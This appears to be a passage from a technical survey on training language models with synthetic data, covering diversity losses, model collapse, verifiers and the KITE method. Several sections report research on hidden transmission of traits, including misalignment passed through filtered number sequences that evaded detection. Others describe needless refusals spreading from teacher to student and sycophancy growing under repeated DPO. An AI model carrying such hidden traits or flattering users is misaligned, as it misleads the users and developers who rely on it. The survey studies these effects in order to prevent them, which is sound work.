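With $\gamma$ set to 2, a token with a probability of 0.9 keeps only 1% of its usual loss, while one with a probability of 0.2 keeps 64%. Training therefore concentrates on less common patterns in the data. A second method, GEM, limits how confident the student becomes, so that it forgets less of what it learned in pretraining. The researchers combined the two in a loss called TOFU. These are the results for Mistral-12B on the short instructions:

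| Training | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Quality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Standard SFT | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 21.2 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR, another loss | 2.9 | 2.0 |

TOFU halved the repetition with a small loss of quality, and the other five models showed a similar pattern. λ-PR (last row) produced the least repetitive responses but by far the lowest quality, which shows the risk of maximising variety alone. An LLM judge scored the quality, so it would be worth checking a sample by hand.

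In mathematics, greater variety helped student models find a correct solution in at least one of several attempts. On the school-level test GSM8K, TOFU raised the share of problems solved this way from 81.7% to 88.0% for Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, but the average success rate of a single attempt fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. Klypa and Cherednichenko describe the average success rates as flat or slightly lower, which understates this drop. The trade-off could suit a student model that will go on to reinforcement learning, where a program can reward the correct attempts, but they have not tested that stage. On these figures, standard SFT would be the better choice for an assistant that gives each user one answer.

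## What a student inherits, and what happens when training is repeated

Besides a narrow range of answers, a student learns its teacher's mistaken dates, needless refusals and biases, because SFT trains on true and false responses alike. If that student then writes the data for the next student, its faults may fade, persist or grow. This depends mostly on what the team does with the old data and whether anything outside the loop checks the new data.

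### Errors that more data cannot remove

The effect of a teacher's errors depends on whether they are random or systematic, a distinction *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) draws in a statistical analysis of distillation. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. If a teacher's answers scatter between 8 and 12 and average 10, a student trained on thousands of them will learn something close to 10 and can become more accurate than its teacher. If the teacher always answers 11, the student learns 11, and more examples reinforce that answer.

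Refusals spread in the same way. If a teacher model refuses harmless questions about medicines, its data will include examples with a refusal as the target response. Searching for words like "sorry" finds many of these, but false statements in fluent prose are much harder to find.

A bias can also reach the student through unrelated examples. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used 22 short scenarios to train one version of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people and another to avoid it. Their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Both versions and the original model then answered science and mathematics questions. The researchers kept only the questions that all three had answered correctly, and the resulting data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

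They trained three students from other base models on these answers. They then tested models on ManagerBench, where a model runs an operation and must choose between meeting its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The table shows how often the teachers and two of the students avoided the harm.

| Model | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
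| Teacher itself | 24.9% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Granite is the more convincing case, because IBM made it and Alibaba made the teacher. However, the effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a Mistral teacher, and Granite then showed hardly any difference. The students' willingness to answer harmful requests did not consistently follow the teacher's either. But the teachers barely differed in their willingness, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether students inherit refusals.

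### Subliminal learning

Tang and Yen's students could have learned from the wording of the answers. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) used training data without words. The researchers told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A program discarded every output that did not match a strict number format. The researchers then trained a copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, without telling it anything about owls.

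The student came to prefer owls too. *Nature* published the research in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that in tests with GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning. When the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers, a student trained on its numbers became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened with reasoning traces, although the researchers kept only those that were correct and looked harmless.

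The teacher and student had to have the same base model or closely related ones. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to a checkpoint the two models probably share.

A theorem in the paper helps explain this limit. It applies when a teacher and student start with identical parameters and training then changes the teacher slightly. That change affects everything the teacher writes, including numbers. When the student takes one small training step to match any of the teacher's outputs, its parameters move towards the teacher's.

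A simplified calculation shows why. Let $\Delta$ be the change that made the teacher different, and let the matrix $J$ describe how each parameter affects the output for some input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$, and the overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is:

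$$\Delta \cdot J^{\top}J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The overlap is positive whenever the two models' outputs differ, whatever the input is about. The calculation doesn't apply if the student starts from different parameters, because the same pattern of numbers can then correspond to a completely different change.

### What filtering can still do

Filtering out mentions of owls cannot remove a signal that lies in which numbers the teacher tends to produce. Cloud and colleagues failed to detect the traits, both with language models and by reading many examples themselves. For data of this kind, choosing a teacher from another model family is a better safeguard than filtering.

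In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect much more fragile in open-weight models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B students with LoRA and varied the rank, which controls how many parameters LoRA adds. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. A preference for dolphins never transferred, and training all the model's parameters eliminated the effect.

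The system prompt also affected how often students mentioned their teacher's favorite animal. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 9% of answers. Students of a wolf-loving teacher that were trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in up to 50% of answers when tested with the same prompt, up to 20% when the test prompt named ChatGPT instead of Qwen, and up to 13% when it was empty. When both training and testing used the ChatGPT prompt, the figure reached 98%.

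The paper's title may be too strong for OpenAI's models, since OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The results do not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only the direction of one small training step, not that a preference for eagles will last through thousands of steps.

Tang and Yen's results are harder to dismiss as a quirk of related models, although they also trained adapters rather than whole models. Their trait may have crossed between families because word choice and emphasis have similar meanings across models, while patterns of digits do not. They traced part of the effect to about 2% of the tokens, where the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers would have continued differently. Leaving these tokens out of the loss reduced the gap between Granite's two students from 23.5 to 9.5 points, while leaving out the same number of random tokens did not reduce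 it. Finding the tokens requires a second version of the teacher with a contrasting trait, which a team worried about an unknown trait won't have.

Having another model paraphrase the answers gave inconsistent results. The gap between the Granite students was 22 points when Qwen2.5-7B did the rewriting, 15 with Ministral-8B and 7 with Granite itself. Later preference training was more effective. A round of DPO on general safety data raised harm avoidance from 28% to 66% in the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher. That was higher than in any student without DPO, but still below the 73% that the original teacher's student reached after the same training. In the Qwen student, DPO raised harm avoidance only from 31% to 39%. A team therefore has some chance of correcting an inherited trait if it knows to test for it.

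### The simplest case of model collapse

Small losses can add up when each model learns from the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which the outputs of one generation of models pollute the training data of the next. In the early stage, models lose information about rare events, and by the late stage their outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary much less.

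Repeated training loses rare material mainly because every dataset is finite, though limited models and imperfect training also contribute. Suppose one training example in a thousand uses a rare dialect. A new dataset of 1,000 random examples has a 37% chance of containing none. If so, a model trained only on that dataset cannot bring the dialect back.

A normal distribution shows the same loss with nothing but random sampling at work. Take 100 samples, fit a normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 new samples from the fitted distribution, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the samples' own mean:

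$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{\sigma}^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

The variance estimate is slightly too small on average because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With $n = 100$, the expected variance falls by a factor of 0.99 in each round. After 100 rounds, it is about 37% of the original ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$).

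| Rounds | Expected variance | Variance in the median run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 50 | 61% | 37% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% |

The median loss of variance is larger than the average loss, because the variance happens to grow in a few runs. The distribution's mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation after 100 rounds.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the formula's bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in the median run still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds. Shumailov and colleagues prove that even with the corrected formula, the variance eventually goes to zero with probability 1. Larger samples greatly slow the decline. With 10,000 samples per round, the expected variance under maximum likelihood falls by only 1% in 100 rounds.

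In the language-model experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's OPT-125m on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from them, and trained the next model on the continuations. Fine-tuning on real text had improved perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text reversed some of that improvement, and the paper reports a loss of 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

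This experiment tests a very small model under demanding conditions. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and so leaves out much of the variety the model could have produced.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that datasets usually grow, and that adding new data to the old keeps the error bounded. The comparison is clearest in linear regression, where in each round the current model labels a new batch of examples with some random noise, and the team then fits the next model.

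Suppose every batch has the same inputs. Let $w$ be the true weights, and let $e_i$ be the error that the noise in batch $i$ adds to a model fitted to that batch alone. If each batch replaces the last, every model copies all the earlier errors and adds its own, so the weights after $t$ rounds are $w + e_1 + e_2 + \cdots + e_t$. If each error has variance $v$, the total variance is $tv$, which grows without limit.

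If the team keeps every batch, batch $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives. Its error therefore enters with a weight of $1/i$, and later batches repeat it at that weight:

$$\hat{w}_t = w + e_1 + \frac{e_2}{2} + \frac{e_3}{3} + \cdots + \frac{e_t}{t}$$

Variances add with the squares of the weights, so the total is:

$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v$$

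The factor $\pi^2/6$ is the sum of the infinite series $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \cdots$.

| Rounds | Error if new data replaces old | Error if data accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Although the error stays bounded, every round after the first makes the model slightly worse in this calculation, because labels from the model's own predictions contain no new information about $w$. The error from the original batch, $e_1$, also keeps its full weight in every later round, so accumulating data does not correct the original mistakes.

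Fresh real data can make the model improve. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analyse a model that receives new real and synthetic data in every round and keeps all of it. Let $\alpha$ be the real share of each round's data, and suppose that on clean data the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-p}$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. After $t$ rounds the error is, apart from a logarithmic factor when the two rates are equal, at most proportional to:

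$$t^{-\min(p,\,\alpha)}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and mostly real data, halving this upper limit on the error takes four times as many rounds. If only 10% of the new data is real, it takes 1,024 times as many. A model may do better than the limit in practice. If the real data stays biased in the same way, however, the model converges to the biased distribution.

In practice, models also learn from one another. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. In their theory, a student can learn entirely from synthetic data without collapsing if its teacher no longer changes. A model that repeatedly learns only from itself collapses, and it can make a second model that learns from it collapse too, even if the second model also learns from a stable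 source.

### What a verifier adds

A verifier changes the outcome because its decisions contain information that the model lacks. Suppose the right answer is 10, but the model's answers follow a normal distribution around 11 with a standard deviation of 2. A verifier that accepts only answers between 9 and 11 keeps 34% of them, and these average 10.08. Retraining on them removes about 92% of the error, and a second round of filtering and retraining brings the average to 10.01.

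This works only if the model's answers vary enough. When their standard deviation is 0.2, the verifier keeps half of them, but those average 10.84 because the model almost never writes anything near 10. A stricter verifier that accepted only answers within 0.1 of the truth would keep only 3.5% of the original, more varied answers.

In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) prove more general versions of these results for linear regression. When checking is tight enough relative to the random variation in the answers, the initial error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. But if training updates only some of the parameters, stricter checking can first reduce the error and then increase it, as fewer examples survive. The frozen parameters also continue to affect which examples pass.

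Their verifier always has the correct answer. If it had also learned 11, it would accept answers around 11 and the error would remain. An LLM judge that makes the same errors as the student therefore gives much less protection than a unit test or a known solution.

### Whether traits grow over several rounds

The theory above concerns accuracy and variety, but a team may worry more that a slight tendency to flatter users will become extreme. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and misalignment, then repeatedly trained on each model's outputs. With SFT, every round started from the original model, and the traits mostly stayed level or faded.

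The exceptions were sensitive to small changes in the setup. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples but faded when it was trained on 26. Ten repetitions of one such run with new random seeds produced no growth. When traits grew under SFT, the text usually became less coherent, and one model eventually wrote little except lucky emojis.

DPO was more dangerous when the researchers kept training the same model. Each round taught it to prefer its latest outputs to those of the original model. Traits reliably grew across many settings, while the text often stayed coherent. Restarting from the original model in each round mostly prevented this. The preference labels always favour the newer model, which real users would do less consistently, but a company that keeps updating one model on feedback from users who like flattery could create similar pressure.

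Roe and colleagues used small datasets and single-turn requests, so their results may not hold for large training runs. The results do suggest that a team should be more careful about continuing to train the last model than about reusing its outputs.

### KITE

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) is the study that comes closest to building an instruction-tuning dataset over several rounds. It defines collapse as a fall in performance on held-out questions. In every round, the researchers return to the same instruction-tuned model and train it on the original human examples plus all the checked synthetic examples so far, which grow by 500 each round.

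The KITE method first estimates what the current student model cannot do. A language model tags each training question with the skills it requires, and a statistical model from educational testing uses the student's right and wrong answers to infer which skills the student has mastered. The student then writes 2,000 questions aimed at its weak skills. To make these questions less predictable, the program multiplies each token's probability by its rank (1 for the most likely token) to the power 0.75, then rescales the results to total 100%. Three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would become 45%, 38% and 17%.

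The student next answers each new question ten times. If all the answers mean the same thing, the question is probably too easy or the student is confidently wrong, and if they are all different, the question may be too hard. KITE uses embeddings to measure how much the answers disagree, giving more weight to those the student assigns a higher probability, and chooses 500 questions from the middle 60% by disagreement. GPT-5-mini then checks the draft answers and corrects any that are wrong.

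The researchers compared KITE with several other ways of generating questions. CDS also targets weak skills but lacks KITE's selection step, and ToEdit makes small changes to generated text. The scores are averages over GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and the science and mathematics parts of MMLU-Pro after five rounds.

| Starting model | Before training | Human data only | Self-Instruct | CDS | ToEdit | KITE |
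|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 71.79 | 71.98 | 72.86 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 60.90 | 60.70 | 61.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 47.63 | 47.75 | 48.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 44.57 | 44.57 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 58.39 | 58.44 | 59.19 |

Keeping the human data prevented an overall collapse, as none of these averages fell below the starting model's. But ordinary synthetic questions still did some harm. Self-Instruct, which added 2,500 synthetic examples to the same human data, scored 0.5 to 0.9 points lower than the human data alone.

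An average can also hide changes in individual skills. When Luo and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on accumulated synthetic data without KITE, its estimated mastery of money problems rose from an already high level, while its weak algebra and scheduling skills got worse. These estimates are rough because no expert checked the skill tags. Still, targeting weak skills was the most important part of KITE. Without that targeting, Llama-3-8B averaged 43.2, slightly below its score before any training. Removing the adjustment to token probabilities lowered the score by only 0.3 points.

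In a longer run with Llama-3.2-3B, scores on all four tests rose in each of nine rounds, by smaller and smaller amounts. The researchers also repeated a version of Shumailov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment with Llama-3-8B. Perplexity on real text rose steadily over five generations with ordinary high-temperature sampling but stayed stable with KITE.

It is hard to call this self-improvement, because GPT-5-mini verified and corrected drafts. Luo and colleagues point out that every synthetic method used the same verifier, so the verifier alone cannot explain KITE's lead. But KITE selects questions on which the student is weak or uncertain, so GPT-5-mini probably had to correct more drafts under KITE. That would give KITE's students more of GPT-5-mini's knowledge from the same number of examples. Counting the corrections under each method would help settle this.

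The gains over human data alone are also small, at 0.7 to 1.0 points, and the results table has some odd features. Luo and colleagues describe the scores as averages of three runs on 500 MATH questions, yet all 35 MATH scores are multiples of 0.2. Single runs would always give such multiples, but most averages of three would not. For two of the models, ToEdit and human data alone have identical scores on all four tests. KITE's lead is consistent across the five models, but it needs replication before a team relies on a one-point gain.

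### How closely practice matches these conditions

Published instruction-tuning projects rarely replace all their data with the outputs of their own previous model. They do discard old responses, as the Allen Institute did when it had DeepSeek R1 answer WildChat's instructions again, but this only changed the teacher, because R1 had not learned from the responses it replaced. NVIDIA's work on Nemotron came closer to training on its own models' outputs alone, because an intermediate model wrote data for the next one. But real users' requests, checking programs and a reward model trained on human judgements also brought in outside information.

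Teams often combine and reuse shared datasets, so accumulation describes them better. The regression result transfers less well because it assumes random errors, which partly cancel out. If a teacher repeats a false claim in every batch, the errors don't cancel, and the $1/i$ weights no longer limit the total error.

It is realistic to assume a reliable verifier for arithmetic, and fairly realistic for code with good tests. The assumption is weakest for advice, history and creative writing, where the checker is usually an LLM judge that may favour related models. KITE mainly tested mathematics and science, so its results provide little evidence about these areas.

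When a developer trains on its own model's outputs, the teacher and student often share a base model. Upstage, for example, reused solutions from early reinforcement-learning runs. Subliminal learning is a more plausible concern in such cases than when R1 teaches a Llama student. The closest match to the published experiments is a small team that fine-tunes one open-weight model with LoRA, has it write data, and trains another copy on that data.

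The supply of fresh human data is the hardest condition to check. New requests from real users keep arriving, which is closer to Wang, Niu and Li's setting than to Shumailov and colleagues'. But some users paste in chatbot text, and some crowd workers secretly use chatbots. A team that counts all of this data as human will overestimate $\alpha$, and its model may improve more slowly than the team expects from the theory.
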